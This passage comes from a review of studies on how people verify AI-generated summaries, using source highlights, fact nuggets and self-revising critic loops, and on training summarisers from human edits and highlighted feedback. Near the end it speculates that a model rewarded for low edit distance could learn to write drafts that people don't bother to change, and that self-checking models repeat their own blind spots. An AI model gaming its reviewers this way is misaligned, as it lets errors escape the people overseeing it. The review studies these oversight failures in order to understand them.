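| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
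| Incorrect answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were 15 seconds faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, while students without highlights accepted 28%. Students with highlights were more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Since half of the answers were wrong, their overall accuracy was lower, about 70% compared with 76%.

The harm is also better established than the benefit. Results varied widely between students. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain on right answers is less than one. However, the scoring may have exaggerated both differences, because the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" when a student ran out of time. This would have raised the slower group's score on wrong answers and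 lowered its score on right ones.

Nguyen and colleagues print some of the wrong answers that students accepted, and these suggest why faster checking let more errors through. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of a football game. The passage mentions three, but the model highlighted two and answered "two". A student who compares the highlights in the answer and the passage finds that they match. To find the third field goal, she would have to read the text between the highlights, which the highlights allow her to skip.

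In another example, a festival costs 420, the organiser has 90 and a youth club will pay 84, so he still needs 246. The model highlighted the right facts but did not subtract the club's 84, and answered 330. Highlights can show that a number came from the question, but not that the model used it correctly.

The researchers estimate that highlights would still raise the overall accuracy of people's verdicts by about 3 percentage points, because models usually answer correctly. By their figures, highlights help overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time and a person checks 100 answers, highlights raise her correct verdicts from about 78 to 82, but also raise the number of wrong answers she accepts from 2.8 to 4.5. The increase in accepted wrong answers matters more if the purpose of the check is to stop errors.

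In SummHelper's small trial, highlighting seemed to make people more careful, but those users had to choose the highlights themselves, while in this experiment the model had already chosen them. The result may not fully apply to summaries, which contain many statements and can leave things out, because the students had only one final answer to judge. The risk seems at least as great for summaries, though, because most of a long source would have no highlights, and anything important the summary left out would be in that part.

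### Single facts for lawyers to check

Another approach is to divide the summary into pieces that people can check one by one. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial. The nine public transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines, too many for a lawyer to reread whenever she doubts a sentence.

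An LLM extracts "nuggets" from the transcript, which are single facts written as complete sentences. Each has a citation to the page and line where it begins and ends in the transcript. A model then grades every nugget as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. It also checks whether the summary's own citations support its statements. The lawyer sees the transcript, the summary and the results side by side, and makes all the changes herself.

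In Farzi and colleagues' example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was valued at $10 million. The cited lines contain the amount but don't mention life insurance. Nine out of ten words in such a sentence may be right, so a reader who judges it as a whole could easily accept it. The prototype marks the citation as insufficient, but also as "accurate" and "covered". Two good marks out of three might reassure a lawyer in a hurry.

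The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same deposition. It marks facts that appear in both summaries in one colour and facts that appear in only one in other colours, and it lists the facts that neither summary includes. This list is its best feature, because omissions are the errors reviewers are otherwise least likely to notice. But an LLM makes the list, so an admission on page 212 won't appear there if the LLM overlooked it.

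Farzi and colleagues, who call their work a sketch of a vision, don't report testing it with lawyers or any other users, or measuring how often the model's grades are right. It is therefore unknown whether lawyers would catch more errors this way. Farzi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. The students who saw highlights also worked faster and accepted more, so greater trust and faster editing alone don't show that the experts checked well.

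Checking every claim would also take time. In one of the collections that Zhang and colleagues split into claims, sentences averaged 4.7 each, so a ten-sentence summary would contain about 47. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take almost 12 minutes. Lawyers would probably check only the claims the model had marked as doubtful, so the result would depend on how accurately the model had marked them.

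### Models that criticise and revise

Some systems use a model to both check and correct summaries, without a person. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) describes a loop with two roles. A critic scores a news summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. If the score is below 5, an editor identifies what is wrong and rewrites the summary, and the critic scores the new version. This continues for up to five rounds. The same LLM performs both roles, but in separate sessions, because it made far fewer edits when the researchers ran both in one.

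Two people judged each of 292 summaries after GPT-4 had revised them. With the best prompt, which asked for both the faulty passage and the type of error, 203 were consistent with the article and 89 (30%) were not. They didn't judge the original summaries this way, so these numbers don't show how many revision fixed. In a separate test, people scored 100 summaries before and after revision. Coherence rose more (from 3.22 to 3.68) than consistency (from 3.47 to 3.73).

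Lee and colleagues also report "editing success rates" of up to 99%, but this is only the share of faulty summaries that the model changed. Like a hospital's count of edited drafts, it doesn't measure whether the changes were correct.

In one test, Lee and colleagues gave the editing model the exact passages that people had marked as wrong, instead of letting it find them. This made no clear difference to automatic accuracy scores, although the passages the model picked overlapped poorly with the human marks. The researchers conclude that looking for the error helps the model more than locating it correctly. People didn't rate the results of this comparison, so the human marks may have helped in ways the scores didn't capture.

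All the original summaries came from older systems that were not LLMs, and their errors were probably easier to find than those in a current model's draft. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM revises its own summaries. The LLM scores each summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a short reason for each score. If any score is below 4, it uses those reasons to rewrite the summary, up to three times.

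People compared the first and final versions for 90 documents without knowing which was which:

| Quality | Judgements that favoured the revised version |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% |
| Overall quality | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% |
| Clarity | 46% |

The overall preference was much closer to the coverage result than to the accuracy result. Raters could evidently prefer a revised summary that covered more even when it was no more accurate. They could also rate two versions as equal, and the paper doesn't report how often they did, so the other 38% for accuracy may include ties as well as summaries that the revision made less accurate.

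Some details of this evaluation are inconsistent. The paper gives the number of raters as 3 in one place and 29 in another. It also says that the researchers chose the documents at random. But average scores across all the study's summaries rose by at most 0.5%, so the system must have left nearly all of them unchanged. In a random sample, most pairs of summaries should have been identical, and people could hardly have preferred one version 89% of the time. Perhaps the researchers made the system revise every summary in the sample.

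The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 33% for accuracy and 39% for coverage, but these are for summaries with low first scores. The groups of such summaries seem to have been tiny. For scientific papers from one source, all the averages are whole or half numbers, which would fit a group of only two summaries. The model itself apparently gave the scores, and a summary it underrated by chance would tend to score higher the second time anyway.

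### When the checker has the same blind spots

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different errors. If two checkers each miss 30% of the errors in a summary and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same errors, 30% get past both, and the second check catches nothing new but still makes people more confident.

A model that checks its own work is close to the second case. If it misread an ambiguous sentence while writing, it will probably misread it again while checking. If it added a false claim learned in training, that claim will look familiar and plausible during the check. Any bias, such as ChatGPT-5's toward sweeping scientific claims, will also affect both steps. Checking in a separate session hides the reasoning used to write the summary, but the model still has the same learned facts and biases.

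Lee and colleagues give an example of the loop failing. The original summary said that Russia's lower house of parliament had approved a bill on new passports for Russian citizens, and people had marked "parliament" as the error. The editor changed a different part and added a claim about Ukrainians facing a "brown threat". Two rounds later, the summary described a bill to speed up passports for Ukrainians. This was still wrong, but the critic gave it full marks and the loop stopped. By then the critic was judging text written by the same model, though one case can't show that this caused the failure.

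Models from different companies may also miss the same errors, since they train on much of the same text. In *HoT*, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, judged answers written by Llama and Gemini models. It recognised 90% of the correct answers but only 44% of the wrong ones. The students without highlights had recognised 72% of the wrong ones, but they judged a different selection of answers to the same kinds of questions, so the comparison is rough. Newer models may do much better than R1.

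LLM judges also do poorly on long sources. On government reports, the combined scores of three LLM judges in *LLM-ReSum* barely correlated with people's ratings of coverage (0.02 at best), while an older program that uses no LLM judge reached 0.58. The paper says these reports average about 27,000 words, but it seems to have counted characters, since it also gives 343 "words" for news summaries of about three sentences. If so, the judges had trouble with documents of only about 4,500 words. *LLM-ReSum* also warns that a bad evaluation can lead to a bad revision, and that models may favour text written in their own style.

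A model seems more useful when it points out possible errors and a person decides whether they are real. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* found errors this way in 128 summaries that earlier readers had passed, and people confirmed most of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues' five judges had flagged. The person can compare a few specific sentences with the source instead of forming an impression of the whole summary, but will still miss whatever the model doesn't flag. Also checking a few randomly chosen unflagged sentences would catch some of those errors and give an estimate of how many the model misses.

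## Training models on human edits and highlights

Correcting a summary fixes only that summary, and the model can make the same mistake in the next one. But an organisation whose staff edit drafts every day also collects thousands of drafts paired with their edited versions, which developers can use to train the model.

The simplest way to use human edits is to train the model to imitate the edited summaries. This discards the drafts, which show what the editors objected to. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) introduced Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT), which trains the model on both versions. They tested it on notes that doctors and scribes had edited in their ordinary work.

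### How an edit becomes a training signal

SALT lines up the draft and the edited summary word by word, using a 1970 algorithm designed for comparing proteins. A word counts as unchanged if it appears in both texts, and changed if the editor added or removed it. Yao and colleagues train the model to be more likely to write words the editor kept or added, and less likely to write words the editor removed.

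Training adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss. The paper gives one loss for each text, summed over its words:

draft loss = Σ (changed × w₁ × Lp + unchanged × w₂ × Lr)

edited loss = Σ (changed × w₃ × Lp + unchanged × w₄ × Lr)

Lp = −log(1 − p)

Lr = −log p

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a word, given the source and the words before it. "Changed" is 1 for a changed word and 0 otherwise, "unchanged" is the reverse, and the w's are weights. Lr falls as a word becomes more probable, and Lp falls as it becomes less probable.

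The second formula seems to contain a misprint. It applies Lp to the words the editor added, which would teach the model to avoid them, contrary to the paper's stated aim. Those words should get Lr. (The appendix also gives the weight for removed words as −1. In the printed formula this would turn the penalty into a reward, so the researchers' program probably differs from it.)

In the paper's example, the draft reads "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The table works out the corrected loss, with every weight set to 1 and invented probabilities:

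| Text | Word | What the editor did | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | patient | kept | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Draft | takes | removed | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Draft | one | removed | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Draft | aspirin | kept | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Draft | daily | removed | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Edited | patient | kept | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Edited | doesn't | added | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Edited | want | added | 0.30 | 1.20 |
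| Edited | to | added | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Edited | take | added | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Edited | aspirin | kept | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The total is about 8.4. More than a third of it comes from "doesn't", the word to which the model gave the lowest probability, so training has its strongest effect on that word.

The alignment compares words rather than meanings, so it penalises "daily" even if the doctor did prescribe a daily dose, and it treats "takes" and "take" as different words. It also can't distinguish a corrected error from a change of style, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

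### What SALT improved

Yao and colleagues used data from Abridge, a company that makes software for drafting medical notes. They first trained T5-small, a very small Google model, on human-written notes for 52,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Ten physicians then edited the model's notes on 215 further conversations, and the researchers used the edits from 70 of them for training. The physicians had changed only about 6% of the text.

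| Training | Edited notes: shared words | Edited notes: shared medical concepts | Original notes: shared words | Original notes: shared medical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on edits | – | – | 36.1 | 49.0 |
| Imitating the edited notes | 57.8 | 61.0 | 34.3 | 46.5 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 62.1 | 34.8 | 47.1 |
| Imitation, with some of the original data mixed in | 59.6 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 48.3 |
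| SALT on both sets of data | 60.4 | 63.4 | 36.3 | 48.7 |

The scores measure overlap with notes that people wrote or edited. SALT's advantage over plain imitation is small, and the margins of error overlap. Mixing in some of the original data helped more. Without it, the model got worse at its original task, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The researchers also checked whether the model repeated its old mistakes. Compared with plain imitation, training with SALT led to 5% less use of words that editors had deleted, but also 7% less use of words they had added. For medical concepts, which matter more than single words, the model used the added ones 7% more often and the deleted ones only 1% less often. Two medical students who ranked 25 summaries of the original conversations preferred the version trained with SALT on both sets of data. The paper doesn't report how many false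 statements the notes contained, so the gains show that the notes came closer to what editors wanted, but not that they contained fewer errors.

Real edits are scarce, so Yao and colleagues also tried "imitation edits". They took summaries that people had written from scratch and treated them as edited versions of the model's drafts. About 46% of the text changed between each draft and its paired summary, much more than in real edits, so the researchers ignored isolated one-word differences and dropped the pairs that differed most. This lowered the share to 19%.

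This let them test SALT on news. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, word overlap rose from 36.4 to 37.0 with imitation and to 37.6 with SALT. Training the same model on XSum, the collection of BBC articles with very short summaries, raised its XSum score from 17.4 to 27.0 but lowered its CNN score from 36.2 to 28.6. Adding CNN examples back, again as imitation edits, raised the CNN score to 37.7 and lowered the XSum score by less than one point.

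### Comparison with preference training

An edit can also serve as a preference, on the assumption that the editor likes her version better than the draft. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain for the preferred text − gain for the rejected text))

Each gain is the increase in the text's log probability since training began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Lowering the loss makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one.

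Yao and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. SALT reached a word overlap of 0.394 with the edited notes, compared with 0.381 for plain imitation. DPO scored slightly lower than imitation, at 0.379 and 0.372 for two settings of β. They attribute this to DPO penalising the whole rejected draft, even though the editor kept most of its words. They suggest changing DPO to penalise only the words the editor removed.

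Later work on much larger models also found that training on edits with DPO can fail, sometimes producing models that repeat text until they reach the length limit. The comparison is still narrow because it used one tiny model and a method designed for pairs of independent answers.

### Edits with written explanations

Editors can explain why they changed something, whereas with SALT the reason has to be inferred from the words. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, collected such explanations in a dataset called DeFacto. Crowd workers who had passed a test checked 2,561 summaries of BBC articles by Pegasus, the model whose drafts Lai and colleagues' freelancers edited. They found errors in 1,821 (71%), and later researchers found errors they had overlooked. For each summary, the workers explained their verdict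 and picked a sentence from the article as evidence. If they found an error, they also wrote an instruction for correcting it and corrected the summary with as few changes as possible.

One summary said that the BBC had denied faking a scene in *Planet Earth II* in which snakes chase an iguana. The programme's title was correct but didn't appear in the article, so the worker wrote an instruction to remove it and deleted it from the summary. Training on this edit teaches a model to stay within its source, even if the reader loses a useful fact.

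The edits were small. On a word-overlap scale where identical texts score 100, drafts scored 76 against their edited versions and 48 against the BBC's own summaries. Workers gave an average of 1.5 instructions per faulty summary, most often to remove or replace something. They agreed only moderately on whether a summary contained an error (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), and hardly at all on whether it misrepresented the article, rather than adding outside information (0.19).

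Liu and colleagues then trained models on the 701 faulty summaries in the training set. One model edits a draft, with or without an instruction, and another, the critic, writes the instructions. The table shows results for the largest model, T0pp, with 11 billion parameters. The support score is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the article supports the summary.

| Version of the summary | Support score | Word overlap with the human edit |
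|---|---|---|
| Pegasus draft | 0.704 | 76 |
| Model's edit, no instruction | 0.835 | 77 |
| Model's edit, instruction from the critic | 0.859 | 75 |
| Model's edit after writing its own explanation | 0.867 | 78 |
| Model's edit, human instruction | 0.904 | 89 |
| Human edit | 0.905 | 100 |

Given a human-written instruction, the model rewrote summaries about as well as a person. Raters judged 97 of 100 such edits more consistent with the article than the draft. Finding the error was harder. Raters called 39% of the critic's instructions useful, 31% partly useful, and the rest not useful. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on these data, replied that no editing was needed for 24% of the summaries, although all of them contained errors.

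Writing an explanation before the edit helped, which suggests that the model learned something from the workers' reasons that it didn't learn from their edits alone. But all these models worked on summaries that people had already found faulty, so they didn't have to detect whether a summary had errors.

### Describing a user's preferences

Many edits adapt a text to the reader's taste rather than correct errors. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, therefore leave the model unchanged and have it write down what the user seems to want. Their method, CIPHER, stores past documents, each with a short description of the user's preferences. For a new document, it finds up to five similar ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then edits the summary substantially, the LLM infers a preference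 that explains the changes, and CIPHER stores it.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the user, with a fixed set of preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and question-and-answer style for film reviews. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance for summaries by almost a third, from 48,269 tokens to 32,974. A model given the true preferences needed only 6,573 tokens of editing, so CIPHER had learned a fairly small part of them. Using one general description of the preferences for all documents was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suits a film review is wrong for a news story.

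In a test with three people, Gao and colleagues told the editors which preferences to apply. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of summaries written using those preferences. Because the preferences were assigned, the test doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn a person's own preferences.

Unlike training, a written description gives the user something to read and correct. By round 115, CIPHER had described the preference for news stories as "Simplified, childlike storytelling with playful language and imagery", which was close to the simulated user's real one. But CIPHER attributes every substantial edit to a preference, even when there is none to infer, as when a doctor corrects a dose. The experiment didn't test such corrections because the simulated user edited only for style.

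### Edits as examples, preferences and costs

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, ask which way of training on edits works best. Developers can train a model to imitate the edited text, or use the draft and the edited version as a preference pair for DPO. They can also reward the model for drafts that need little editing, as measured by edit distance.

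The answer depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Under the paper's assumptions, one round of editing shrinks the gap between the model's answers and the ideal ones:

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

Here γ is the smallest chance that the user turns a draft into the ideal answer. If γ is 0.2, the edited texts may still have 80% of the original gap, and a model that imitates them will have it too. DPO only needs the edit to be better than the draft, so partial corrections should affect it less. It instead requires the pairs to cover the kinds of text the model might write.

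Misra and colleagues tested this with editing users simulated by an LLM, Qwen 3 32B. No people edited anything. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,000 summaries, and the simulated user edited them either to meet all of its preferences or to meet only a random selection. The researchers then measured how much editing each trained model's summaries needed from a thorough user, as edit distance divided by the length of the draft:

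| Training | Learned from thorough edits | Learned from partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Edits as examples | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Edits as preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Examples and preferences together | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Switching between the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones. Combining examples and preferences in one loss worked best for summaries. For emails, DPO alone did best with both kinds of edits.

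Misra and colleagues recommend switching because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall across all the tests, though its lead over the combined loss was tiny (0.159 against 0.161). After trying each model once, the program picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √(log t ÷ n)

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the program has used that model. Subtracting the second term gives rarely used models another chance, and α sets how large a chance.

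The researchers used edit distance as a reward only to choose between finished models. They analysed training on it mathematically but did not run it because it was difficult to implement, so this option, the riskiest, remains untested with summaries. Lai and colleagues found that edit distance barely correlated with quality, so a model trained to minimise editing might learn to write drafts that people don't bother to change.

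### Liked and disliked passages

Editing takes effort, and a reader can often see that a passage is bad without knowing how to fix it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), annotators only highlighted what they liked and disliked in the model's output, and the model did the rewriting. These highlights differ from source highlights, which mark the source text to guide a draft.

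Llama 3.1 8B wrote long answers to questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. Four annotators marked passages in 277 answers and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It misrepresents what the source actually says". They marked 145 passages as liked and 1,303 as disliked, or almost five disliked passages per answer. Llama then revised each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each of the 1,303 revisions produced a pair of nearly identical texts for preference training, with the later version preferred.

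For comparison, the researchers trained other models on 277 pairs of each of several kinds. Four people then judged the models' answers to 40 new prompts in 263 head-to-head comparisons. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Two independent answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
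| Answer before and after the first fix | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and fully revised answer | 277 | 1612 |
| Steps of revision, random selection | 277 | 1620 |
| All steps of revision | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on all the steps leads the one given ordinary preference training by 169 points, which means it would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The true lead could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. Most of the benefit came from comparing an answer with its own revision instead of with an unrelated answer. The extra pairs added little, since the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

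Annotators took 455 seconds to highlight and rank two answers, only 36 seconds longer than ranking alone. They had negligible agreement on which passages to mark, but CH-Wang and colleagues note that nobody had to mark everything, so leaving a passage unmarked doesn't mean that an annotator approved of it.

The method suits readability better than accuracy. Annotators had instructions to "briefly skim" the document, so they would have missed many statements it didn't support. Llama also rewrote the passages itself, and the researchers did not verify that each step was an improvement. Training on the steps with ordinary DPO sometimes ruined the model, so the researchers had to use a variant designed for similar texts.

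### Turning criticism into rewards for single words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, skip the rewriting and convert criticism directly into a reward for each word. Standard reinforcement learning gives a whole summary one score, which doesn't show the model which part was bad. In Text2Grad, each word in a praised passage gets +1, each word in a criticised passage gets −1, and every other word gets 0. The basic update to the model is

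update = Σ reward for the word × direction that makes the word more probable

so a reward of −1 makes the word less probable. The full method also counts rewards for later words, since an early word can lead to a later mistake, and it discourages large departures from the original model.

The training annotations came from GPT-4o, which read a post and its summary, reasoned about the summary's strengths and weaknesses, wrote a short critique and picked up to two good and two bad phrases. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce the same kind of critique, then used this model to reward another copy of Llama that wrote the summaries. The main results therefore come from training on GPT-4o's critiques, although the researchers say the method also works with human critiques.

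The summarisation test used 5,000 Reddit posts with human summaries, 500 of them for evaluation. Higher scores mean more wording in common with the human summaries:

| Method | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human summaries | 0.195 | 0.032 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per summary | 0.262 | 0.075 |
| Text2Grad without GPT-4o's reasoning step | 0.275 | 0.085 |
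| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o, for reference | 0.203 | 0.030 |

The article's text gives a ROUGE-L gain of 6.7 points over reinforcement learning with single scores, but the table shows 2.9. The 6.7 is the gain over DPO. The scores don't measure accuracy, and the small trained model's wide lead over GPT-4o shows that they depend more on matching the dataset's style than on general quality.

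The reward model was also inaccurate. It found 43% of the words that GPT-4o had marked as bad, and 42% of the words it labelled bad were ones GPT-4o had not marked. Wang and colleagues argue that wrong rewards do more damage than missing ones. Labelling about 70% of the words instead of a few phrases lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, which supports their argument.

### Correct edits that teach a model to invent

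A correct edit can still be bad training data. Suppose a doctor adds a test result that she has just heard from a colleague. A model trained to produce her version from the old notes, which don't contain the result, learns to write plausible results without evidence. Jeong and colleagues estimated that over 45% of edited notes contain such additions, and then measured the harm from training on them. They criticise SALT for assuming that every clinician's edit is suitable for training. Their estimate is based on records from one company, Abridge, which also supplied SALT's data.

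Real edits were too private to publish, so researchers had GPT-5.5 simulate them. It edited draft hospital summaries for 5,821 admissions to match the content and style of what the patients' doctors had written. The researchers then trained three small open models on the results. After training, the models' summaries covered more of what the doctors had included, but the patients' notes supported less of their content. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2.92 to 1.95. Nurse practitioners compared summaries from the original and trained models for ten admissions and found the original model's better supported in eight.

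To fix this, GPT-5.5 compared each edit with the patient's notes before training and reversed those the notes didn't support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept most of the improvement in coverage, with little or no loss of accuracy. The nurse practitioners rated these models' summaries at least as well supported as the original model's in nine of the ten cases. However, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians on only 78% of a sample of 150 edits to one model's drafts.

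### Errors that the editor misses

Filtering edits can't remove an error that the editor left unchanged. If a draft wrongly says a woman fell down the stairs and the editor leaves the sentence alone, the sentence goes into the training data as approved text. SALT rewards the words in that sentence twice, because they appear unchanged in both versions.

If a model learns to imitate edited texts exactly and editors add no errors, its new drafts have the same error rate as the old drafts had after editing. Training therefore helps least with the errors that people find hardest to see. Suppose two kinds of error each appear in 10% of drafts, and editors catch 90% of one kind and 20% of the other. After three rounds of drafting, editing and training, the first kind appears in 0.01% of drafts and the second in about 5%. The drafts look much cleaner, but almost all the remaining errors are the kind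 that editors usually miss. Low catch rates are a realistic worry, since the physicians who edited drafted messages missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

Training on edits also doesn't correct omissions that editors miss, because the missing facts appear in neither the original summary nor the edited one.

DeFacto shows how errors that workers miss can get into training data. Liu and colleagues trained one model to edit a summary only if it needed editing. Workers had found no error in 299 of the 1,000 training summaries, so for these the target output was the unchanged draft. Later researchers found a 26% error rate among such summaries. If that rate holds for these 299, the model was trained to leave about 78 faulty summaries unchanged.

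The harm from a missed error depends on the training method. In a preference pair, the error appears in both texts, so the comparison does little to encourage or discourage it. But CH-Wang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the fully revised answers, including any errors left in them. Text2Grad gives a reward of 0 to words that are neither praised nor criticised, so a missed error is directly rewarded only if it is part of a praised phrase. A reward for low edit distance is the most dangerous, because it penalises the model for a true statement that the editor rewords but not for a false one that nobody notices.

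The experiments with simulated editors can't show any of this. GPT-5.5 had the doctor's summary to copy from, and the simulated users in the studies by Gao's and Misra's teams checked every draft against a list of preferences. None of these experiments simulated an editor who was in a hurry or inclined to trust a fluent draft. The mathematics in Misra and colleagues' paper also assumes that a user has some chance of turning any draft into the ideal answer, but that chance is zero if the draft contains an error that no editor ever notices.

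A second check before training can catch some of what the editor missed. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that logs each bullet point a support agent changes. An LLM checks the edited version for correctness and completeness, and people check a sample. Only pairs in which the edit is clearly better than the original go into training. The system doesn't add bullet points that the agent left alone to the training data as approved examples.
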